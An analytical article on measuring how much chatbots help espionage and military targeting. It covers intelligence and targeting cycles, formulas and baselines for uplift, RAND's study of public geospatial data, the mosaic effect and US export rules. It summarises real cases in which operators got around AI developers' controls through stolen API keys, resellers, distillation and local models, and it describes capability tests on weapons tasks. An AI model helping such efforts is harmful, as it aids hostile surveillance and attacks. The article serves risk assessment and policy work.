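# Chatbot Uplift for Espionage and Attacks on Foreign Militaries

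## What chatbots, tradecraft and uplift mean here

Chatbot uplift for espionage and military attack is the extra ability that a foreign intelligence officer, an arms engineer or an armed group gets from a general-purpose chatbot, beyond what they could do without one. A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company offers to the public for any task, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Tradecraft is intelligence services' own word for their working methods, from finding and recruiting sources to analysing and reporting. Developers and governments have to judge how large the uplift is, because almost anyone can buy access to these chatbots, and every restriction on them also affects people who mean no harm.

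### Chatbots in late 2026, and how people reach them

Chatbots can now do more than answer typed questions. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that a single model can converse, write software, translate, solve some advanced mathematical problems and reason about strategy. They estimate that roughly one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models.

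Developers have also connected the models to tools. A chatbot with search looks things up while it composes an answer. A coding agent writes a program in the user's project folder, runs it, reads the error messages and revises the program until it works, often for long stretches without a human reply. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some offenders who asked for engineering help in conversation, others who had the model carry out steps of an intrusion on their orders, and a few who let groups of agents work for hours or days with little supervision. An assessment of a chatbot therefore has to cover the model together with its tools.

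The easiest way to use a chatbot is through a free account, and free accounts are enough for serious work. Anthropic found an Iranian operator developing malware through free accounts spread over 16 single-user organisations. Businesses and programmers mostly pay for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The developer identifies each of these customers by a secret key, so thieves steal keys to pass as the customer. Anthropic also describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the activity appeared under the owners' names.

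Resellers also make it harder to tell who is using which model. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and resellers relay requests through accounts registered elsewhere. The developer can see the relay but not the person using it, and one relay that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Those customers may not know which model they are using either. Anthropic says that one criminal group sold cheap "Claude" access that actually led to a different model. It also says that the Chinese developer Moonshot sent it almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers in ten days and showed them Claude's answers as the work of Moonshot's model Kimi. These are one company's claims, partly about a competitor, but if they are true, a user's belief about which model helped him is weak evidence.

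The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it without an account. The developer cannot see the requests or withdraw the copy, which limits enforcement. In Mali, a consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to engineer a telephone-surveillance platform, but the finished platform ran on local models on the customer's premises. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work, but the platform kept running.

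### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence services describe their routine as a cycle, though official accounts divide it into different steps. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* has five: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* adds evaluation as a sixth, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* has a separate step for exploitation, between processing and dissemination. "Tasking" is a common name for the first step, in which someone in authority decides what they want to know. In practice, the steps don't always run in order. Analysts go back for more material halfway through, and readers often ask for another report after a finished one.

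Collection includes secret methods, such as running human sources and intercepting signals, as well as reading published material, such as the foreign newspapers and magazines the CIA mentions. Open-source intelligence is intelligence produced from material lawfully available to the public. The U.S. Intelligence Community counts commercial databases as open sources, even if access costs money.

As a harmless example of these steps, suppose a trade ministry has a small office that reports on shipbuilding in Maravia, a fictional country, using only public sources.

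| Step | What the office does | Where a chatbot can help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | The minister asks whether Maravian yards can deliver more ferries next year | Splits the question into smaller ones |
| Collection | Staff gather annual reports, port notices and trade magazines | Searches the web and suggests titles the staff had missed |
| Processing | Staff translate the material and enter launch dates in a spreadsheet | Translates, and writes a script that fills the spreadsheet |
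| Analysis | An economist concludes that late engine deliveries are holding the yards back | Looks for gaps in the argument and proposes other explanations |
| Dissemination | The office sends the minister two pages | Drafts and shortens the text |

Nothing in the table is secret or sinister, and most of it would be the same if it covered frigates instead of ferries and its reader were an admiral. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that processing takes up substantial resources, and a system that reads and translates quickly is an obvious way to save labour at that step.

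### How armed forces choose targets

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means. It draws heavily on intelligence, and much of it is done by staff at desks. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach it as a cycle. The online reference entry *Targeting warfare*, on doc.surf, lists the six phases: end state and commander's objectives; target development and prioritisation; capabilities analysis; commander's decision and force assignment; mission planning and force execution; and assessment.

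NATO allies do not fully agree on what a target is. In *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting manual, a target can be any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means to produce a physical or psychological effect, including a change in attitudes. A radio audience can therefore be a target. The United States recorded a reservation and kept a narrower definition, under which a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. The British government publishes the manual on its website as *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2017), so a chatbot that recites the phases of targeting gives an adversary nothing new.

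American and NATO forces also use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, uses this sequence as its framework. "Find" means identifying someone or something of interest, and "fix" means establishing where that person or thing is at a given time. Intelligence agencies employ people called targeters to do this, often when no attack is planned, because an agency also has to find a person before it can watch or recruit him. Espionage and attacks therefore begin with much of the same work, and a chatbot that reduces this work helps with both.

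### Uplift in plain words

Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm someone caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The Maravia office can serve as an example of the harmful case. With a chatbot, it might finish a note in four days instead of three weeks, or cover five countries instead of one. It might also read provincial newspapers in a language nobody on staff knows.

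How much of this counts as uplift depends on what the office had before. If it already had good translation software and knew the trade press well, the gain is smaller. The choice of this baseline is central to any formal definition of uplift.

The kind of gain also depends on the user. The Anthropic testers expect AI to give low-resource groups expertise they have never had, and to let states do more with the limited number of analysts and engineers they can employ. They add that shortages of materials will probably still hold back many of both kinds of actor. They also acknowledge that their tests do not measure uplift directly. A model's score on a task shows what the model can do, but not how much a trained intelligence officer gains from having it.

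### How the subject differs from biological weapons

Much of the thinking about dangerous uplift comes from work on biological weapons, where the typical worry is that a novice will learn to make something catastrophic. Anthropic built its biological classifier, a separate model that blocks prohibited requests, to keep known biological weapons out of novices' reach. Espionage and conventional weapons (those that are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) differ from this case in several ways.

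The people involved often work for a state. A military intelligence service already has trained staff, money, secret sources and colleagues to ask, so a chatbot that would transform an amateur's prospects may save it only some time, though that can still matter a great deal. The Anthropic testers argue that much of what has shielded people and facilities from intelligence targeting is the cost of paying analysts to sift and connect data that are already online or for sale, rather than secrecy. If so, a model can do damage without revealing any secrets. The argument is plausible, but its force depends on how far labour, rather than access or equipment, was the obstacle in a given case.

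Much of the work is also lawful somewhere. Arms manufacturers design missiles under government contract. Reading a foreign navy's press releases is legal in most places. American agencies must collect intelligence by methods that are lawful under American law, though this does not protect the countries they spy on, and other countries' services work under their own rules. A developer that wants to forbid "espionage" or "weapons work" has to decide whose espionage and which weapons, a question that hardly arises with a plan to release smallpox.

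Single requests also tend to look ordinary. In a Russian procurement case, Anthropic found that the quote requests, tender documents and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane". But the same user also had Claude help write briefings to his director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who saw only one request from the Maravia office, such as one to translate a port notice, could not tell whether a ferry company or a naval staff had sent it.

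The harm also varies widely. At the low end, a foreign official gets a better briefing, which may change nothing or even calm a crisis. At the high end, a weapon hits a target it would otherwise have missed, and people die. A single rule covering both cases would be too strict for the briefing or too lax for the weapon.

The difference between biology and espionage is one of degree. The biological cases that Anthropic published in 2026 involve working scientists, some with state support, whose research could serve medicine or weapons. The company concluded that a classifier cannot reliably infer a user's intent in such work. But biology has a core of knowledge that a developer can withhold from nearly everyone without making the chatbot much less useful, while translation, programming and research, the skills that matter most to an intelligence office, are the reasons people buy a chatbot.

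### Public chatbots and the systems that armed forces buy

AI that armed forces buy or build for themselves is a separate matter. The developer of a public chatbot sets the rules of use and can refuse a request or close an account, whereas the government that commissions a military system decides who may use it and for what, and intends it to help with military work. Whether a state should own such a system is a question for arms control and the law of war, and the safeguards on public chatbots have no bearing on it.

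Control over access still separates chatbots from specialised military AI, but the technology no longer clearly does. Pruet and colleagues distinguish narrow applications, such as image recognition and late-phase targeting, from general models, but observe that the line is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. Open-weight models blur it further because a defence institute can download one and turn it into an in-house tool. One Chinese researcher in Anthropic's weapons cases ran a self-hosted model on an internal network while also using Claude.

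That also limits what restrictions can achieve. Rules about public chatbots would not cover a model that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security. Anthropic quotes its chief executive's warning that such a model may be the most dangerous one.

### From the first disclosure to 2026

Public evidence that state-linked groups use chatbots dates from 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly named five such groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft started from the infrastructure of hacking groups it already tracked and passed what it found to OpenAI, which closed the groups' accounts. This method could catch only groups that Microsoft already knew about.

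The groups' requests were modest. The Russian group, which Microsoft links to a military intelligence unit, researched satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to the war in Ukraine. The North Korean group looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea and drafted text probably meant for deceptive emails. One of the Chinese groups asked about intelligence agencies, prominent people and regional politics, which Microsoft compared to using a search engine. Neither company had seen a particularly novel method of attack.

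OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks beyond what public tools without AI already provided. People quoted this conclusion for some time afterwards. It was an early statement about uplift that specified a baseline, but it covered only hacking. It agreed with earlier tests of GPT-4, which could do far less than the models of 2026. Neither company reported measuring whether the groups' intelligence work had improved.

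The disclosures of 2026 are much broader. In March, Microsoft published a follow-up on AI as tradecraft. In June, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorted a year of Anthropic's investigations into hacking with AI by a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. In September, Anthropic reported on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance and, as a new category, conventional weapons. The report included six weapons-related cases from China, Russia and Yemen. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and warned that they are not typical misuse, so they show what some users attempted but can't be used to estimate how many others did the same.

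## Defining uplift over public sources

OpenAI concluded in 2024 that its models gave state-linked hackers little beyond what public tools already offered, but it did not quantify "little", so nobody outside the company could tell how much extra help would have changed that conclusion. The claim that chatbots help spies is even vaguer, because a major intelligence service and a lone amateur can ask the same chatbot the same question, and one may gain a great deal while the other gains nothing. To test the claim, an assessor has to specify the actor, the task, the baseline (what the actor has without the chatbot) and the outcome that counts as success.

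Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise use "uplift" in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* to mean what a person gains over conventional tools. They object that red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, usually ends once the output appears. Testers rarely find out whether anyone could act on it, or what a determined person could do with an ordinary web search.

Not everyone uses the word "uplift" this way, so an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what was measured. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) applies the word to changes in a biology assistant's benchmark scores when the conditions of access change, and states that these scores do not measure human capability.

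### Actor, task, baseline and outcome

One unusually explicit definition of uplift comes from work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define the actor, task, baseline and outcome before they measure anything. The actor has a little scientific training, which for the chemical cases means at least one college course but no completed degree in the field. The task is to plan an attack, in stages that the researchers list in advance. The baseline is public tools, including a conventional search engine. To measure the outcome, experts score each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, in scenarios with at least 100 casualties.

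Their results show why the baseline matters. By one measure, the model's instructions sometimes matched an expert teacher's in all four weapon domains, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. Good instructions and a large gain over public tools are different findings. (Several of the researchers work for Amazon, which develops models itself, and they tested the model before release, so the result does not describe what a deployed chatbot would do.)

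This definition doesn't fit espionage as it stands, because Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded people with medium or high skill, which would rule out a foreign intelligence service's specialists. Their distinction between help with creating a plan from scratch and help with improving an existing plan is still useful. An amateur usually needs the first kind of help. An intelligence officer more often has a draft, a file and a colleague who knows the subject, so a test that makes everyone start from scratch will miss most of what the officer might gain.

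Choosing a task also takes judgement. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. They add that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on the prompt, the connected tools and the setting. "Espionage" is too broad to test, and "translate a port notice" is so narrow that almost any result would be uninteresting. A task between the two works better, such as writing a complete report on a question that a real reader might ask.

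Outcomes also differ in how close they are to harm. The Maravia office, the fictional trade ministry's shipbuilding desk, could count finished reports, accurate reports, or decisions that its reports improved. Finished reports are easy to count but are the weakest evidence that anyone is better informed. Improved decisions matter most, but an assessor would struggle to attribute them to a chatbot. The claim that "chatbots help spies" is too vague to be proved false. A testable version might be that, among analysts who know no Maravian, those with a chatbot need half as long to write a report that independent experts judge accurate as those with a search engine and translation software.

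### What holds each actor back

A chatbot makes a difference when it relieves the limit that is holding someone back. Vaccaro and colleagues call for research on whether models supply information people lack, speed up work people could already do, or suggest approaches people would not have considered. For spying and military attack, the limits that matter most are language, staff, specialist knowledge, access and equipment. The following table gives a rough judgement for four kinds of actor, as a starting point for choosing a test. Real actors will differ from it.

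| Actor | Usually short of | A chatbot may relieve | A chatbot mostly leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Specialist knowledge, languages, time | Explanations, translation, simple software | Equipment, materials, access to guarded places and people |
| Armed group | Engineers, linguists, reliable supplies | Some engineering and language work | Parts, testing facilities, a safe place to work |
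| Small state | Analysts, linguists, specialists in narrow fields | Reading and drafting in volume, programming | Secret sources, advanced industry, costly sensors |
| Major service | Analysts' hours, access to secrets | Sorting, translating and drafting on a large scale | Trusted human sources, proof that a report is true |

Chatbots can most easily make up for a lack of language skills, since translation is among the things they do best. A lack of staff is the next easiest to make up for, at least in desk work. It is harder to judge how much chatbots make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. They can explain a technical field to a beginner, but the beginner may not notice errors, and a specialist who would notice them may not have needed the explanation.

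Chatbots don't make equipment less scarce. If an armed group can't get a component, a better design that needs the same component is no use to it, and a capability test of the design would not help an assessor judge the group's prospects. But a group that has the parts and lacks only one engineer could gain far more from a chatbot than its general level of skill suggests.

A chatbot usually cannot give someone access to secret information. For example, it cannot learn from public documents what a foreign cabinet said in private yesterday. Hacking is the main exception, because a coding agent can help someone break into a network. Help with public documents and help with hacking need separate tests, since a model can be excellent at one and poor at the other.

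The table suggests that a chatbot will almost never let a major service do something it could not do before, and will mainly change how much work the service has the resources to do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make a related point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They require every misuse analysis to name the malicious actors and their resources, because individual hackers and state-sponsored groups will probably use different methods.

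### The formulas

Let p₀ be the probability that the actor succeeds at the task without the chatbot, and p₁ the probability with it. Two simple measures compare them:

Difference in success: D = p₁ − p₀

Ratio of success: R = p₁ ÷ p₀

If the actor would succeed either way, time is a better measure. Let t₀ be the time the task takes without the chatbot and t₁ the time with it:

Ratio of times: T = t₀ ÷ t₁

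A ratio of 1 means no change, and a larger ratio means improvement. The time ratio divides the old time by the new time so that it also rises as the chatbot becomes more helpful.

Measuring uplift as a difference in the chance of success can rank cases in the opposite order from measuring it as a ratio. Suppose an amateur's chance of success at a harmful task rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, while a trained service's chance rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The ratio is 5 for the amateur and 1.5 for the service. But over a thousand attempts each, amateurs would succeed four more times and the service 200 more times. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the same warning about relative figures, with the example that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It recommends stating increases in absolute terms.

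Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless prefer a ratio as the main measure. They define U as the performance of people working with the model divided by that of people working alone, so U = 5 means people perform five times as well with the model. They like that the ratio is easy to understand and has no units, which in their view allows comparison across tasks that different researchers score differently.

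That last advantage is weaker than it looks, because performance can be a success rate, a number of items per minute or a mark out of ten, and doubling a mark does not necessarily double the chance of success. If a report needs eight marks out of ten to be useful, an improvement from two to four gives U = 2 but no useful report, while an improvement from seven to eight gives U of about 1.1 and makes the report useful. A careful assessor would publish the underlying scores with the ratio, as Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to do.

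The ratio also has no finite value when the actor's unaided performance is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that a model has turned an incapable person into a possible threat and that the case deserves the closest scrutiny. This is sensible for amateurs, although a small trial in which nobody succeeds does not prove that the true chance of success is zero. The flag will almost never apply to a major service, however much harm the extra help allows, because the service could nearly always do the task somehow without the model.

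An assessor may also want to know whether the human adds anything. To measure this, Vaccaro and colleagues divide the performance of people with the model by the performance of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. If the ratio is below 1, the people would have done better to work without the model or to leave the work to it. This is useful to know because if the model does nearly all the work, the user's training matters less and the gain may extend to many more people.

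None of these measures includes the number of attempts. Imagine that a service makes 50 attempts a year at some task and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, which gives 20 successes. With a chatbot it has staff time for 80 attempts, still at 40 per cent, and gets 32 successes. D is 0 and R is 1, but the other side suffers 12 more successful operations. To capture this, let n be the number of attempts and h the average harm of a success:

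Extra expected harm = (n₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (n₀ × p₀ × h₀)

Nobody can estimate all six quantities for espionage with any confidence, and h may be close to zero or very large depending on what the foreign government does with the result. The formula is still useful for checking what a given test leaves out.

### A report that takes sixty hours

Suppose the minister asks the Maravia office for a long report on every yard in the country. Using a search engine and printed directories, the staff take 60 hours to write it, including the checks they make as they go. With a chatbot, they have a complete text after 20 hours. The ratio of times is 60 ÷ 20, or 3.

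But the chatbot has mistaken a launch date for a delivery date, and one of its sources is about a different yard. The staff spend 15 hours tracing every claim back to a document, which raises the total time to 35 hours and lowers the ratio to 60 ÷ 35, or about 1.7. An assessor who stopped timing at the first complete text would have overstated the gain. The measured time should include checking whenever the user needs a reliable answer. Someone who doesn't mind errors, such as a propagandist, could skip the checking and keep the ratio of 3.

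The finished report contains only information that was already public. The uplift is zero when measured by new facts and 1.7 when measured by time. People who disagree about whether chatbots help spies are often using different measures.

A gain in speed becomes a gain in scale when the office uses the saved time to write more reports. If the office has 1,680 staff hours a year for such reports, it can write 28 by hand or 48 with the chatbot. The 20 additional reports could cover countries that the office had never had time to study.

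The time ratio can also overstate uplift when the report is a small part of a larger project. If the project takes 600 hours in all, saving 25 hours on the report shortens it by only about 4 per cent. If everyone has to wait three months for a yard to publish its accounts, the report may be finished no sooner. Claims about attacks need particular care, because a chatbot may greatly speed up one piece of desk work in an operation whose pace depends on people, vehicles and weather.

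### Which baseline to choose

How the same 35-hour report compares depends on the alternative way of doing the work. The hours in this table are invented, and each figure includes enough checking to reach the same standard.

| Without this chatbot, the office would use | Hours | Ratio of times | What the comparison can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine, with no AI | 60 | 1.7 | How much does AI add to public sources? |
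| A hired expert who reads the language | 30 | 0.9 | Does the chatbot replace skilled help? |
| An open-weight model | 42 | 1.2 | What would the office lose if the developer blocked it? |
| Last year's chatbot | 38 | 1.1 | What does the new version add? |

Someone could quote 1.7 to alarm the public or 0.9 to reassure it without making up either figure, just by choosing a different baseline. Each baseline suits a different question, so the assessor has to decide which question to answer before choosing one.

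Most definitions of uplift use public tools without AI as the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues list open documents, search engines and commodity software, and Gupta and colleagues add community forums. This is the natural baseline for judging what AI has changed, but it requires more care than it used to because some search engines now place an AI-written summary above the results, and a test group that is supposed to work without AI may be reading one.

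The hired expert is the right comparison for an actor that has money and can find an expert willing to take it. A small state can hire a retired engineer or a translation firm, but it may still prefer a chatbot that is slower than the engineer because the chatbot is cheap, always available and unlikely to expose the work to the press. A time ratio of 0.9 doesn't measure these advantages. An armed group that no respectable expert will work for cannot hire one, so using the hired expert as its baseline would badly understate the uplift.

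An open-weight model is the most useful comparison for a developer deciding whether to refuse a request. If the foreign office can do nearly as well with a model it downloads and runs itself, a refusal adds only seven hours to each report. The refusal may still be worthwhile, but its benefit is those seven hours, not the 25 that AI as a whole saves.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reverses the same comparison for developers who publish weights. It recommends the most intensive testing and outside audit for an open-weight release that exceeds the best closed models, standard tests for one that matches them, and lighter measures for one well below them. The framework also notes that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm the model could cause after others have adapted it.

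Comparing one model with another also assumes that people use only one of them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that someone could do more harm by combining two models with slightly different strengths than by using either alone. The Chinese weapons researcher in one of Anthropic's cases used Claude while also running a self-hosted model. His case shows that at least some users work with more than one model, but not that the combination gave him anything extra.

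### Baselines that already include AI

If a developer compares each new chatbot only with the last one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any model failing the test. Suppose an actor's chance of success at some harmful task was 10 per cent before chatbots existed, and a developer accepts any new model that adds less than five percentage points over the models already available. Six models follow, each adding three points, and all of them pass. Together they have raised the chance of success by 18 points, to 28 per cent.

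*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the two choices pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. It warns that a shift to post-AI baselines could let every model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable, and it recommends that developers state which baseline they mean.

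The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar choice in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), between a static historical standard and an assessment of marginal risk, the added risk over some reference point. Williams and colleagues add two more baselines, human performance on a task and the company's own previous model, but focus on another, a competitor's model. They counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks as of October 2025. At least six of those frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

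The argument for such provisions is that if a foreign service can get the same help from another developer, a strict developer loses customers and protects nobody. Williams and colleagues answer that before relaxing its safeguards, a company would have to know how capable the rival model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how much the change would raise the total risk. Companies find the first two hard to establish even for their own models. Williams and colleagues also doubt that other industries would accept the argument, since an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax safety on the grounds that a competitor had caused more deaths.

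*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a further possible danger, that each company takes account of the risky systems it expects from its competitors and so behaves recklessly because it assumes the others will. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the strongest objection to judging open-weight releases against earlier ones, a practice it calls "a slippery slope". Since nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, each release would permanently raise the baseline for the next.

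The fixed, pre-AI baseline has problems as well. It becomes more outdated every year, and test participants who have used chatbots daily since school may be poor stand-ins for people of 2023. It is also little help in deciding whether to refuse a single request, because one developer's refusal can't undo the whole industry's progress. It makes sense to report both comparisons. The pre-AI comparison shows how much has changed since then and whether governments should be worried, while the comparison with what is available now shows what one developer's restriction could achieve.

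### "It is all public anyway"

The most common objection to restrictions is that a chatbot only repeats what anyone could read, and sometimes this is right. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an open language model that supplies biological information already on Wikipedia, and conclude that the model duplicates an existing risk. California's law on advanced AI also makes an exception for information publicly accessible elsewhere.

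RAND, an American research organisation, examined a version of the argument long before chatbots. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies removed many maps and databases from their websites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wanted to know whether such material helped attackers. *Mapping the Risks* (2004) looked at both what information an attacker would need and what federal agencies were publishing.

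The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and major initiatives that published geospatial information (information about places and their features). From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about important sites. They then judged whether each dataset was useful to an attacker and whether the same information was available elsewhere. To answer the second question, they searched over 2,000 non-federal websites and examined more than 300 alternatives.

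Fewer than 6 per cent of the 629 datasets, at most 37, looked useful. Fewer than 1 per cent, at most six, looked both useful and unique, and agencies had already restricted those. The researchers found no critical dataset, meaning one that an attacker could not have gone ahead without. Because they had deliberately picked the most suspicious-looking datasets, the share of useful ones among all federal geospatial data was presumably lower.

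RAND also found that public sources had abundant information for choosing and locating a target, but little of the detailed, current information needed to plan an attack. Attackers were more likely to get that by other means, such as direct observation. If that still holds, a chatbot's ability to find plenty of public information about a place is weak evidence that it can help plan an attack.

*America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), the short version of the study, sets out three filters for deciding whether to restrict a source: its usefulness to an attacker, its uniqueness, and how restricting it would help and harm society. The third filter matters because many other people use the same data, such as fishing crews who need accurate charts and emergency services that need up-to-date maps. Similarly, a translator, student or shipping clerk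 may ask a chatbot the same question as a foreign officer.

The study gives good support to the limited claim that removing one public dataset will seldom stop a determined attacker. It is weaker evidence for the wider claim that chatbots add nothing, because it concerned terrorists and other attackers on American soil, not foreign services with years to spend on a subject. It is also more than twenty years old, and far more commercial data are on sale now.

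The biggest difficulty is judging uniqueness. RAND counted a dataset as replaceable if an attacker could readily get similar information elsewhere. Its own trained researchers needed several person-months to establish what was available. The work needed to find this information helped protect it, and a chatbot with search reduces that work. "Available to the public" can describe a page that anyone can find in a minute or information scattered across forty documents in three languages that nobody has compared.

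Kapoor and colleagues offer a fuller way to examine such claims. Writing about open-weight models, they define marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves, as well as on what one actor can do.

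The framework has six steps. Suppose a foreign service sends deceptive emails to officials. The assessor first describes the threat, including who sends the emails and with what resources. The second step is to establish how often such emails succeed today, and the third is to identify which filters and training already protect the officials. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model adds risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainty. Considering existing defences often changes the answer, since an email filter may catch a deceptive message whether a person or a model wrote it.

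When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, but meant they were insufficient on their own to show an increased risk. In two analyses of their own, they judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024 and concerned much weaker models, so it is no longer a reliable guide. The method remains more useful, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

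### The mosaic effect

Harmless facts can become sensitive when someone combines them. Intelligence agencies call this the mosaic effect, because the picture in a mosaic appears only when the tiles are assembled. In Maravia, a shipyard advertises for welders, a port notice lists a closed dock, and a trade magazine reports that an engine maker is running late. These facts are all public, but together they might let the ministry work out that the new ferry will miss the summer season, which the yard has been careful not to announce.

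The strongest reply to "it is all public anyway" is that public facts can be combined to reach a conclusion that was not public. RAND's figures do not address this, because the researchers explicitly excluded new and potentially sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources. They wrote that their results did not rule out an attacker doing so. They also judged each dataset separately, so one that looked useless alone would have passed even if it was useful alongside others.

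Assembling a mosaic of public facts mostly takes reading, translating, matching names and dates, and noticing inconsistencies, so the Anthropic testers' argument about the cost of analysts applies fully here. But if a needed fact was never published, a chatbot can only guess it.

Guesses are a problem because the chance of error grows with each uncertain fact a conclusion depends on. If a conclusion depends on five independent facts, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 59 per cent. A model that quickly combines many facts can produce a fluent but wrong picture, and checking it takes hours, as the example of the 60-hour report showed. A good analyst would ask which of the five facts could be wrong without changing the conclusion.

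The mosaic argument can also be abused. The US Supreme Court accepted a form of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), when it allowed the agency to withhold details that might look trivial to an outsider. But any fact might be the one somebody is missing, so the argument alone would justify withholding everything. Developers face the same temptation to overuse it when they decide what a chatbot should refuse.

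An assessor can test this by giving two groups the same public documents and the same amount of time, with a chatbot for only one group, and comparing how often each reaches the correct combined conclusion. The documents need to be identical because otherwise the test would mix better searching with better reasoning. If the groups do equally well, the mosaic argument does not support a restriction on that task. If the chatbot group does much better, the public availability of every document does not rebut the argument.

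### Facts and help in US arms-export rules

American law already separates information from assistance. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations control the export of weapons and of "technical data", roughly the information needed to design, make, repair or use them. The definition excludes information in the public domain, which is published material that people can generally get from sources such as bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences. It also excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

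The same regulations also control "defence services", which include helping foreign persons design, produce, repair or use a weapon, and giving foreign forces military training and advice. An American generally needs approval to provide such a service even if all the information he relies on is in the public domain. For example, he may publish an aerodynamics textbook that a foreign missile bureau then buys, but he needs permission to use the same textbook to help the bureau's engineers correct their design.

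The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, a separate set of rules, come closer to covering espionage. Since 2021 they have required Americans to get a licence before knowingly supporting the military-intelligence services of China, Russia and certain other countries. The rules can cover services as well as goods and technology.

The law distinguishes between reciting what a textbook contains and reading a user's own design, finding the fault and proposing a correction. A chatbot can do both. The second resembles the engineer's work at the bureau, even if every principle involved is published. So a developer's defence that the information is public is incomplete, at least as a matter of policy. The legal position is less clear, because the definition of a defence service predates chatbots and was meant for people and companies that know whom they are helping.

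The legal distinction also does not measure uplift, because the regulations classify conduct by type. Poor advice to a foreign army can be a defence service even if it leaves the army no better off, and a published article that solves the army's hardest problem may need no licence. An assessor still has to find out how much the advice or article helped.

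## Testing what chatbots can do on intelligence and weapons tasks

An experiment that measures uplift needs a comparison group that does the task without the chatbot. Finding and paying these people takes time, so developers and auditors often publish tests without one. In a capability test, a model attempts a task and someone grades the result. In a compliance test, someone sends harmful requests to a publicly available chatbot and records whether it answers or refuses.

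The Maravia office could appear in either kind of test. To test capability, an assessor might give a model a stack of port notices and have experts mark the report it writes. To test compliance, he might ask a public chatbot for the same report while hinting that he wants to sabotage the yard.

A rough formula shows why neither result is a measure of uplift. Let m be the model's chance of completing the task by itself, c the chance that a user gets it to help at all, and p₀, as before, the user's chance of success without it. Suppose the user hands over the whole task, and falls back on his old methods if the chatbot refuses. His chance of success is then c × m + (1 − c) × p₀, and subtracting p₀ gives the uplift:

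D = c × (m − p₀)

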